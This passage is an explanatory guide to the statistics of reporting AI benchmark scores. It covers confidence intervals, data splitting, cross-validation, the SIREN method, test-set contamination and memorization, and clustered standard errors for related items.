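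Many demanding benchmarks are already small, partly because expert-written items are expensive. The contract-reading data set CUAD has 510 documents and cost an estimated 2 million dollars. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, has 75 competitions. Reporting on half of them would leave 37 or 38 items and give a margin of about 15 points at a pass rate of 70 percent. A team with so few items may do better to choose its model on other data and keep the whole benchmark for reporting.

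The example below compares three formulas for a candidate that passes 48 of 50 reporting items. The textbook formula, also called the Wald interval, calculates the standard error from the measured score. Wilson's interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities instead. It excludes a true rate if, at that rate, a score at least as high as the measured one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5 percent. The last three columns give each method's coverage on 50 items for three true pass rates.

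| Method | Interval for 48 out of 50 | True rate 70% | True rate 95% | True rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.6% to 101.4% | 93% | 92% | 64% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Exact | 86.3% to 99.5% | 97% | 99% | 98% |

The Wald interval extends above 100 percent, which is an impossible score. Its lower end is also about 4 points higher than those of the other intervals, which makes the model look better than the evidence supports.

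Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely gives 86.5 to 98.8 percent here, almost the same as Wilson. However, the paper's simulations average over pass rates from 0 to 1, while an honest interval must have at least 95 percent coverage at every pass rate. Wilson's coverage is only 92 percent at a true rate of 98 percent. For most scores the difference is minor and Wilson is a sensible default. A developer who wants to support a strict claim about a very high or very low rate, such as a rate of harmful answers, should use the exact interval despite its extra width.

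Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works with thousands of items but deliberately give no sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. In the example with 500 reporting items and a score of 70 percent, the endpoints of the Wilson and textbook intervals differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

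### One candidate from one arbitrary division

Cox raised the objection that, because the split is random, two people can analyse the same data in the same way and get different answers. Vovk tested how serious this is by generating artificial data sets in Cox's set-up and splitting each one 100 times. When the true effect was moderate, whether the result was statistically significant often depended heavily on the split.

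Suppose two analysts independently split the same 1,000 items in half, and both select the same candidate, which passes about 70 percent. Their reported scores will typically differ by about 2 points, half the margin of error each publishes. They may also select different candidates, and then their intervals will be for different pass rates.

Rasines and Young reply that using all the data doesn't remove arbitrary choices, because the analyst still picks the selection rule and many selection methods are themselves partly random. But they advise keeping the influence of randomness low.

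Analysts who divide the items differently may choose different candidates, but each analyst's interval still has its stated coverage for the candidate that analyst chose. A customer who receives one model needs an interval for that model. Trying several divisions and publishing the most flattering result would make the interval invalid, because the reporting items would then have influenced the choice. A team can rule this out by publishing the random seed, the number that determines the division, before it scores anything. Averaging over many divisions would make the answer less arbitrary, but each division may select a different candidate, and Rinaldo and colleagues say it isn't clear how to combine the resulting intervals.

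Splitting also helps when a developer has to convince other people. *Is data splitting good for you?* argues that outsiders will be sceptical of cleverer ways to correct for over-optimism, and describes reserving part of the data as the gold standard.

### After the result is published

Once the team has published its interval, it can read the failures on the reporting split, fix the problems it finds, and add the items to its training data. The interval remains valid for the version the team tested but does not apply to a changed version.

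Retraining on all the data is the most tempting change, because a model trained on more data is usually better. *Cross-validation* (2021) analyses this practice, which it calls data splitting with refitting, for models that predict an outcome from a set of variables. After refitting, the standard error from the reporting split is too small, because it leaves out both the variation in quality between models trained on different samples and the average difference between a model trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it.

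Suppose that the true pass rates of models from different training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the extra data brings no improvement on average. By a rough calculation, the coverage of the interval of plus or minus 4.0 points would fall from 95 to about 89 percent for the retrained model. If the extra data instead added 2 points on average, coverage would fall to about 78 percent, though most of the misses would be harmless because the model would be better than the interval suggests.

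In the simulations in *Cross-validation*, the error was small enough that it "is not a major worry in practice". Those simulations used simple statistical models refitted by the same fixed procedure. Retraining a language model can involve choosing a new checkpoint and settings, so the new version may differ more from the tested one. A team that wants a strict guarantee can release the exact version it tested. If it retrains on all the data, it needs new items for a new interval, because the reporting split is now part of the training data.

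## Repeated splits and cross-validation

The score from a single split depends partly on the random seed, so a team can try several seeds and report the highest score. Suppose the team has 1,000 items, and one candidate, with a true pass rate of 70 percent, is so far ahead that it wins on any half of them. Its score on the other half varies across splits with a standard deviation of 1.45 points. If the team tries 20 seeds and publishes the highest score, that score will be 2.7 points too high on average, and the usual interval of plus or minus 4.0 points will contain the true pass rate only about 79 percent of the time.

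Averaging the reported scores over many splits makes the result depend much less on the random seed, but makes the standard error harder to calculate.

### Averaging over many divisions

The leading candidate's reported score contains two errors. The 1,000 items may suit it better or worse than the whole population does, and the reporting half may suit it better or worse than the other half. Each contributes a standard error of 1.45 points. Averaging over R random divisions shrinks only the second:

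SE = √( 1.45² + 1.45² / R )

An analyst might instead treat the R scores as independent measurements and divide their standard deviation by √R. The table compares the two calculations, in percentage points. The last column gives the coverage of a 95 percent interval based on the analyst's calculation.

| Divisions | True standard error | Standard error from the spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
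| 5 | 1.59 | 0.65 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.46 | 49% |
| 100 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 16% |

The analyst can make the error estimate based on the spread across splits as small as they like by generating more splits. But every split reuses the same 1,000 items, so the differences between splits can't show whether those items as a whole happened to favor the candidate.

Adding more divisions soon does little to reduce the true standard error. By the formula, going from one division to five narrows a correct interval by 22 percent, and going from five to ten by another 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the same two percentages in a simulation of SIREN, their method for reporting scores after a search for better prompts.

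### Cross-validation and its standard error

Cross-validation is a more systematic way to reuse data. Statisticians developed it for predictive models trained on the data at hand. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides n data points into K equal groups (often ten), called folds. The analyst trains a model on all but one of the folds, measures its errors on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The average of the n errors is the cross-validation estimate.

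The naive standard error is the standard deviation of the n errors divided by √n. It would be right if the errors were independent, but each data point helps to train the models that the analyst tests on other points. Let a₁ be the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

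[ a₁ + (n/K − 1) a₂ + (n − n/K) a₃ ] / n

The naive formula keeps only a₁. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani simulated a classification problem with 90 data points and 1,000 variables, only four of which mattered. The naive 90 percent intervals missed the fitted model's true error rate 31 percent of the time, and the estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65. With ten folds, an average correlation of less than 0.02 between errors is enough to produce that factor, because each error can be correlated with 89 others.

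Estimating the covariances from the same run doesn't solve the problem. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation average from a single run is unbiased for every distribution of data. The analyst can average the squared errors, the products of errors within a fold, and the products of errors from different folds. These three averages have expected values a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², where μ is the true average error, a₁ is the variance of a single error, and a₂ and a₃ are the covariances within and between folds. That gives three equations for four unknowns. If all the errors in a run are high, the analyst can't tell whether μ is high or whether the errors rose together by chance. The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates that use extra assumptions or more than one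 run.

### Which model the estimate describes

After cross-validation, an analyst normally trains a final model on all the data and reports the cross-validation estimate as that model's error. Bates and colleagues show that it is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on many samples of the same size than of the final model's own error. The average corresponds to procedure performance and the final model's error to generalized accuracy.

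When a linear formula is fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard method, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted formula. The model's true error depends only on its coefficients. If the linear formula is correct and the noise follows a bell curve, the residuals and the coefficients are independent once the input variables are fixed. The cross-validation estimate therefore contains no information about whether the training sample produced a good or a bad model. An analyst would learn just as much about the model by cross-validating a second data set with the same inputs and fresh outcomes.

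The difference matters most when a model has many variables relative to the amount of data. If the number of variables stays fixed while the sample grows, the difference becomes negligible compared with the standard error. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate did follow the final model's own error, but only weakly.

Bates and colleagues nevertheless built an interval for the final model's own error, because they found a way to measure how far the cross-validation estimate typically falls from it. Their method, nested cross-validation, works as follows:

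1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimated error.
2. Train one model on all the remaining folds and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between these two numbers. Part of this squared difference is noise from the small test fold, so subtract an estimate of that noise.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions, then average the results. The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the naive standard error.

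In simulations like the earlier one, the nested intervals, nominally 90 percent, missed the final model's error 13 percent of the time with 90 data points, compared with 28 percent for naive intervals. With 200 data points, they missed 8 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent. The nested intervals were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as the naive ones. The paper proves that step 4 gives an unbiased estimate for a slightly smaller sample, but the evidence for the intervals' coverage comes from experiments. With ten folds and the paper's 200 random divisions, the algorithm as written trains 20,000 models, which rules it out for models that take as much computation to train as a language model.

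*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives valid intervals for a different target, the average true error of the K models trained during cross-validation. The intervals require independent data points and a stable learning algorithm. One version of the stability condition concerns how much the model's error on a new data point changes when one training example is replaced, minus the change in its average error. The mean square of this difference must shrink faster than 1/n. If the number of folds stays fixed at, say, ten, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the pattern of errors across data points converges as the sample grows.

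Under these conditions, the gap between the cross-validation estimate and its target behaves like an average of n independent terms, one for each data point, so a simple standard error works in large samples. The 31 percent miss rate concerned another target and only 90 data points, so it doesn't contradict this result. Bates and colleagues point out that stability may fail in small samples or with many variables. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) also distinguishes the average error of the K trained models from its expected value over new samples. Anyone who reports a cross-validation interval therefore needs to say which of these the interval is for.

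### Choosing among finished models

Most of this theory concerns models retrained in every fold, but a team choosing among finished checkpoints or prompts trains nothing on the benchmark items. Cross-validation adds nothing for a single finished candidate, because its scores on the K folds average to its score on all the items. The candidate's results on individual items are independent, so the textbook standard error applies.

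Cross-validation becomes relevant again when the team selects a candidate separately for each fold. It picks the best candidate on the other K − 1 folds, scores that candidate on the held-out fold, and averages the K scores. Selection now takes the place of training. The least-squares theorem does not apply here, because the team fits no coefficients. Results from different folds are still correlated, because each item helps choose the candidates tested on other items.

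The average is a fair estimate of how well the selection rule performs when it has K − 1 folds to choose with, but not of how well the released candidate performs. In the example of 20 equally good candidates with a true pass rate of 70 percent, the cross-validation score averages 70 percent over many repetitions. In some repetitions the same candidate wins every time, and the cross-validation score is then exactly that candidate's score on all 1,000 items. This is the ordinary winner's score, which is at least 2.7 points too high on average. For the overall average to be 70 percent, the cross-validation score must be too low on average in the repetitions where different candidates win. If the candidates are nearly tied, the score is therefore especially likely to be inflated when one candidate wins in all ten folds, a result that a team would naturally find reassuring.

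The stability conditions of Bayle and colleagues hold if one candidate has a clear and lasting lead, because replacing a single item then almost never changes the winner. They fail when different candidates are nearly tied, because replacing one item can change the winner to a model that passes a different set of items.

### How SIREN works

Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN for a team that has already searched for good prompts or programs and wants to report the result. It gives every candidate a weight instead of picking one, which avoids abrupt switches between near-tied candidates.

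1. The team finishes its search on development items and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. It takes a separate pool of items and randomly divides them into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. It computes each candidate's score on the scoring part and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Candidate k, with score s_k between 0 and 1, gets the weight

q_k = exp(s_k / τ) / [ exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ) ]

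This formula is called the softmax, and τ is its temperature, which is unrelated to a language model's temperature setting. A low τ gives almost all the weight to the top scorer, and a high τ spreads the weight more evenly.

4. The team multiplies each candidate's score on the held-out part by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the expected score of a lottery that releases candidate k with probability q_k.
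5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the sums.

To build the interval, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the final average. An item contributes directly when it is in the held-out part, and indirectly when it is in the scoring part and shifts the weights. SIREN adds up both effects over all the divisions, subtracts the average contribution, and multiplies each item's total by a random number from a bell curve. Repeating the multiplication 2,000 times with new random numbers shows how much the result would vary with a new pool of items. Each time, an item gets one random number however often it appears, so the calculation doesn't count extra divisions as extra data. None of these steps requires another search.

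Zhang and colleagues prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples, provided the shortlist is fixed and the weights change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, coverage of the 95 percent interval ranged from 93.9 to 95.9 percent. In another simulation, leaving out the indirect effect lowered coverage to as little as 91.7 percent.

A separate test compared smooth weights with hard selection, which gives all the weight to the top scorer. It used two candidates, 500 items, five divisions and a temperature of 0.1. Coverage stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 percent with smooth weights, whatever the gap between the candidates, but fell to 89.8 percent with hard selection when the true pass rates differed by roughly 4 to 6 points. In that range the winner often changed between divisions, which affected the result. The bootstrap did not capture this variation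 because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the calculated indirect effect is zero. When the candidates were equally good, switching between them did little harm, and coverage with hard selection was 93.6 percent.

This failure is mild compared with the effect of the winner's curse on naive intervals. The comparison also measures each method against its own target. At a gap of 4 points and a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives the better candidate only about 59 percent of the weight, so the two methods estimate different quantities.

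### What SIREN's interval covers

The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which makes the difference much larger. Suppose a shortlist has ten prompts, one with a true pass rate of 76 percent and nine with 66 percent. Ignoring noise in the scores, the best prompt gets the weight

e^0.76 / ( e^0.76 + 9 e^0.66 ) = 10.9 percent

SIREN gives a prompt that passes every item only e, or about 2.7, times the weight of one that fails every item. With ten prompts on the shortlist, an equal share of the weight would be 10 percent each. SIREN's target is therefore 67.1 percent, close to the shortlist's plain average of 67.0 percent. A team that releases the best prompt needs an interval for that prompt's score, which is 76 percent. SIREN's interval can have perfect coverage for 67.1 percent and still almost never contain 76 percent.

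A lower temperature would bring the target closer to the winner. At 0.01, the best prompt in this example gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight. But when candidates are nearly tied, the weights at that temperature change almost as abruptly as under hard selection. Good coverage at 0.1 is not evidence that the interval still works at 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 freely downloadable models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two methods, random search and the prompt-optimization software DSPy, at four computing budgets, which gave 176 combinations of subject, model, method and budget. Each search used 100 items, and a separate pool of over 1,000 items was kept for reporting. They compared several ways of reporting the result against the same reference, the value of the softmax-weighted shortlist on the pool.

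Against that reference, SIREN looks far better than reporting the winner's score on the whole pool. For mathematics prompts from random search, the winner's score was too high by 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was close to zero. For the same prompts, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

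These "right answers" assume that the team releases the weighted mixture. With random search on mathematics at the smallest budget, Phi-3.5 scored 19.2 percent with the default prompt. SIREN's figure for the tuned version was 17.4 percent, so tuning appeared to do harm. But when the researchers chose a winning prompt on one half of the pool and tested it on the other half, that prompt scored 23.3 percent. With about 625 items in the test half, a 95 percent interval runs from about 20 to 27 percent. A developer who relied on SIREN's figure would probably have discarded a prompt that was better than the default.

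### How much of the difference is luck

Across all 176 combinations, the winner's score on the whole pool exceeded the common reference by an average of 1.85 points. Some of this gap is the winner's curse, and some arises because the chosen candidate really is better than a mixture of the whole shortlist. Another of the paper's baselines helps to separate the two. It picks a winner in each of ten divisions, scores it on the held-out half, and averages the results. These scores are free of the winner's curse but still exceeded the reference by about 1.0 point on average, so more than half of the 1.85 points reflects a real difference between the chosen candidate and the mixture. The remaining 0.8 points probably overstates the winner's curse, because winners chosen on half the items are slightly worse than those chosen on all of them.

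In an appendix, the researchers compare each method with its own target instead. The average error is then 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each gives the right answer about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. This confirms that the large gap in the main results came mostly from the choice of reference.

The appendix treats the observed items as the whole population, draws new samples from them, and takes a candidate's average on all the observed items as its true performance. If those items happened to suit one prompt, that luck counts as real ability. The comparison is therefore informative about benchmark accuracy but not about how far the winner's score would fall on new items, so it doesn't show that the winner's curse adds only 0.22 points.

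A simulation with equally good candidates avoids both problems, because every way of choosing or weighting them has the same true performance. With 500 items and 50 candidates, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. The naive 95 percent interval covered the true performance 49.3 percent of the time, and every miss lay entirely above it. SIREN's interval covered it 94.4 percent of the time. In a similar simulation, the researchers gave one system 50 candidates and an equally good system three, then compared their best scores on the same items. The system with more candidates scored higher 94 percent of the time. SIREN does correct the winner's curse, but its correction is for a mixture. For a team that releases a single prompt, that correction is useful only if the candidates are about equally good.

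SIREN's target also differs from procedure performance. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for one model on the law questions by repeating the whole search on five development samples with two seeds each. The prompts the tuner returned averaged 35.2 percent on separate items, close to SIREN's estimate of 35.0 percent from a single search. However, when they scored that search's weighted mixture on the same separate items, the 95 percent interval for its difference from the returned prompts ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the two targets agree to within a point. A company that plans to rerun its tuner for every customer would need many more independent development samples to measure procedure performance precisely.

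## When splitting a benchmark does not produce independent data

Splitting removes the effect of selection only if the developer had no access to the reporting split while training and choosing the model. A public benchmark may not meet this condition, no matter how a team splits it.

### A model that has memorized some of the answers

Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the tasks in the item population. It has also memorized the answers to 30 percent of a public benchmark of 1,000 items, and the memorized items are no easier or harder than the others. It passes all the memorized items and 60 percent of the rest, so its expected score is

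0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 percent

The team randomly divides the benchmark into halves of 500 items. Each half contains about 150 memorized items, so the model scores about 72 percent on both, with a 95 percent margin of error of 3.9 points. Although the two scores agree, memorization inflates both by three times that margin.

In general, a model with a true pass rate of p that has memorized a share m of the items gains

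m × (1 − p)

Memorizing 30 percent of the items adds 12 points for this model but only 1.5 points for one with a true pass rate of 95 percent. Weaker models gain more from memorization, so contamination can also change which candidate wins. A clean candidate with a true pass rate of 67 percent would usually lose to the contaminated one on the selection split, and the contaminated model's inflated score on the reporting split would seem to confirm the choice.

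### How much exposure raises a score

A model doesn't always memorize an item it sees in training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as well as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. These gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the solutions without getting better at mathematics.

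These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems unaided. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to frontier models. But the experiment shows that finding test items in a training corpus isn't enough to tell how many points they added to a model's score.

Rebuilding a benchmark with new items measures the inflation more directly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write GSM1k, 1,205 school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. A lower score on the new set is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20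 percent for guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed drops at almost every model size. For a single model that solves about 70 percent of the problems in each set, the difference has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 3.6 points, so chance could plausibly explain a drop of 2 points but is unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Contaminated models could still be capable. Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems despite a 6-point drop.

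The best models of the time showed almost no drop, but this doesn't prove that they had never seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models can solve similar new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The formula above is consistent with this explanation, because a model that already solves nearly everything has little to gain from memorizing answers.

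### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence of exposure. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in its input. They did this for 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

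| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had passed every HumanEval problem and could reproduce 96 percent of them from memory, so any random half of HumanEval would also have given it a perfect score.

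The adjusted scores are not estimates of true performance, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items without having memorized them. In the earlier example, marking the memorized items wrong would give a score of 42 percent to a model with a true pass rate of 60 percent. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 percent because it had recited all but 6 of the 164 items. It passed all six, which gives an exact 95 percent interval from 54 to 100 percent. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE passed about 92 percent of the leaked items and 86 percent of the others. Even the 86 percent may be too high, because the strict matching rule misses items that the model memorized imperfectly. The study leaves little doubt that ERNIE had seen these tests, but it can't be used to estimate how well the model would do on new ones.

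### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February. The benchmark's tasks come from public code repositories that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description.

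OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Contamination especially helps a model on flawed tasks. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 remembered the name from Django's release notes. A skilled programmer without that memory could write a working fix and still fail the tests.

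Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models depend on familiar code. For each model examined, human experts found clear evidence of recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks. The researchers then disguised the repositories by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting the code near the fix, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so that figure probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.

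To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27 percent of them both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but it is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only 4 points, which a test of 110 tasks could easily miss. Some of the drop on SWE-bench Verified may also reflect useful knowledge, since a programmer who maintains Django benefits from a model that can recall its file names.

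A developer can instead remove problems the model may have memorized. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged problems from the headline scores in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7. This removes the clearest cases, but a model can benefit from having seen a problem without showing signs the screen detects. The remaining problems may also be easier or harder than the full set.

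### What a gap between two splits can show

If an evaluator publishes half of a benchmark and keeps the other half private, a model that trains on the public half should score higher on that half. The table shows how this would affect a model with a true pass rate of 60 percent.

| Public items memorized | Private items memorized | Public score | Private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
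| 30% | 30% | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| 30% | None | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |

The gap between the public and private scores measures only the difference in the model's exposure to the two halves. It can be zero because the model was exposed to neither half or because it was exposed to both equally, and the private score can be wrong even when the gap is large.

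*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports a likely case of training on one split and a likely case of training on both. The benchmark is XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. mDeBERTa, whose documentation lists the development split as training data, scored 100 percent on that split in English and 89 percent on the test split. XLM-R-large scored 99.8 percent on the development split and 100 percent on the test split. Its documentation doesn't specify which splits it trained on, but exposure to both would explain the lack of a gap. The same model scored only 52.3 percent on languages without known contamination, though it may have done worse there partly because it knows those languages less well.

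Even without contamination, two splits will differ by chance. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 1,000 tasks for tool-using agents into public and private halves and tested 20 models. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average difference was +8.4 for OpenAI's models, +5.2 for Google's, +4.8 for Anthropic's and +3.8 for the open-source models.

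For a single model with a pass rate of 70 percent, such a gap has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the largest gaps are hard to explain by luck that is independent for each model. But the 20 gaps are not independent, because every model faced the same two halves. If the public half happened to be a little easier, almost every model would do better on it, which could explain why nearly all the gaps are positive. An easier public half would not explain as easily why OpenAI's gaps are larger. Related models may share strengths that suit one half, and the companies' tool-calling systems also differ. Bandi and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as direct evidence of contamination.

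Estimates of a model's ability can differ between two parts of a benchmark even without contamination. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, divided 820 reasoning problems into 615 for publication and 205 to keep private. They tested the models while all 820 were still private, and estimated each model's ability separately on each part, using a statistical model of item difficulty. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. The median gap between them was 0.13 units on a scale where the models spanned about 3, and 5 percent of the gaps exceeded about 0.45. These figures provide a baseline for later models, but they do not show that the published problems will stay uncontaminated.

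Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. Their published intervals imply a limit of roughly 0.12, slightly below the median gap in the clean data, so the rule would flag about half of the models with no prior exposure. The limit is probably too low because the formula counts five AI judges' scores for the same answer as separate observations, which makes the standard error too small. Comparing new gaps with the 0.45 from the clean test would wrongly flag far fewer models.

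The evaluator must assign items to the splits at random, because if the public items are older, easier or from different sources, a gap in scores may reflect those differences instead of exposure. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, find the same problem in statistical tests for contamination. One method tests whether a model is more familiar with a suspect set than with a set it has never seen. It was correct in 28 of 32 trials when the two sets were closely matched, but produced false alarms when they differed in style or content. Across three methods and 335 trials, only 201 results were correct, and no method reliably identified which split of a benchmark a model had trained on.

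An evaluator who can't assign items at random can measure the gap between a model's scores on public and fresh questions, then subtract the same gap for a model known to be clean. *CoEval* (2026) describes training a small model to memorize 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100 percent on them and 74 percent on 100 fresh questions, a gap of 26 points. A clean model had a gap of about 10 points, which suggests that the public questions were easier, so *CoEval* attributes the other 16 points to memorization. The subtraction assumes that the public questions are easier for both models by the same amount, and with so few questions the result could be off by 10 points or more.

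### Questions that belong together

Items can also depend on each other even when no model has seen them. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and coding benchmarks take many tasks from one repository. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

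The clustered standard error accounts for this. Let s̄ be the average score, n the number of items, and SE the ordinary standard error. Miller gives the formula

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group. If a model tends to pass or fail related items together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items in a group are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel and the formula returns the ordinary standard error. For groups of equal size k with a correlation of ρ between their items, the standard error grows by a factor of about

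√( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

Suppose a reporting split has 500 questions, ten on each of 50 passages, and a model answers 70 percent of them correctly. The ordinary 95 percent margin of error, which treats the questions as independent, is 4.0 points. If results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, that margin should be multiplied by √3.7, or 1.92, which gives 7.7 points. The split is then as informative as about 135 unrelated questions, and the ordinary interval would cover the true score only about 69 percent of the time.

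Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times |

The formula needs a fair number of groups. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from at most 12 repositories, too few for the usual bell-curve approximation to be reliable. Whether to group tasks by repository also depends on what the interval is meant to describe. Someone interested only in new tasks from the same repositories can treat those repositories as fixed. A claim about Python projects in general would rest on at most 12 examples that were not chosen at random.

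### Splitting by group

Widening the confidence interval isn't enough if related items end up on both sides of the split. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions on each of 100 passages, and a team assigns individual questions to the two halves at random. Each half then has about five questions on every passage. A prompt that happens to suit these passages is likely to be selected, and its score on the reporting split will be inflated for the same reason.

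If 20 equally good candidates each have a pass rate of 70 percent, results have a correlation of 0.3 within passages, and luck is independent between candidates, the winner's score on the reporting split would be about 3.9 points too high on average. The team can avoid this by randomly assigning whole passages, 50 to each half. The expected excess is then zero, and the margin is the 7.7 points calculated above.

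All translations and near-duplicates of a problem, and all variants of one template, must also go into the same split. If item A is a translation of B and B shares a passage with C, all three belong in the same split. Coding tasks need particular care because the repository snapshot for a later task may contain the fix for an earlier one.

Items in different benchmarks can also be related. The development split of AfriXNLI, a test in African languages, comes from XNLI's validation data, so a model trained on XNLI has an advantage on AfriXNLI. Grouping related items can also prevent false signs of contamination. The study of leaked items found matches for 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, in all four models. But WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can sometimes produce one sentence by altering the other.

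### Keeping items out of reach

The simplest protection is to keep the items private, but an evaluator usually has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes only sample items that aren't used for scoring, but some providers still receive the real ones under standard terms of service. Patel and colleagues tested models under agreements that forbid training on the data. GSM1k relied on the belief that companies don't normally train on such data, and held back some extra problems in case that was wrong. A random reserve of this kind makes a leak easier to detect, because the evaluator can later compare scores on the items it sent with scores on those it didn't.

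Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could study the faulty tests in SWE-benchVerified because the tasks were public. Private answers can also go out of date. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked their earlier benchmark of Thai law and found that, after two years, 2.3 percent of its citations no longer matched current law.

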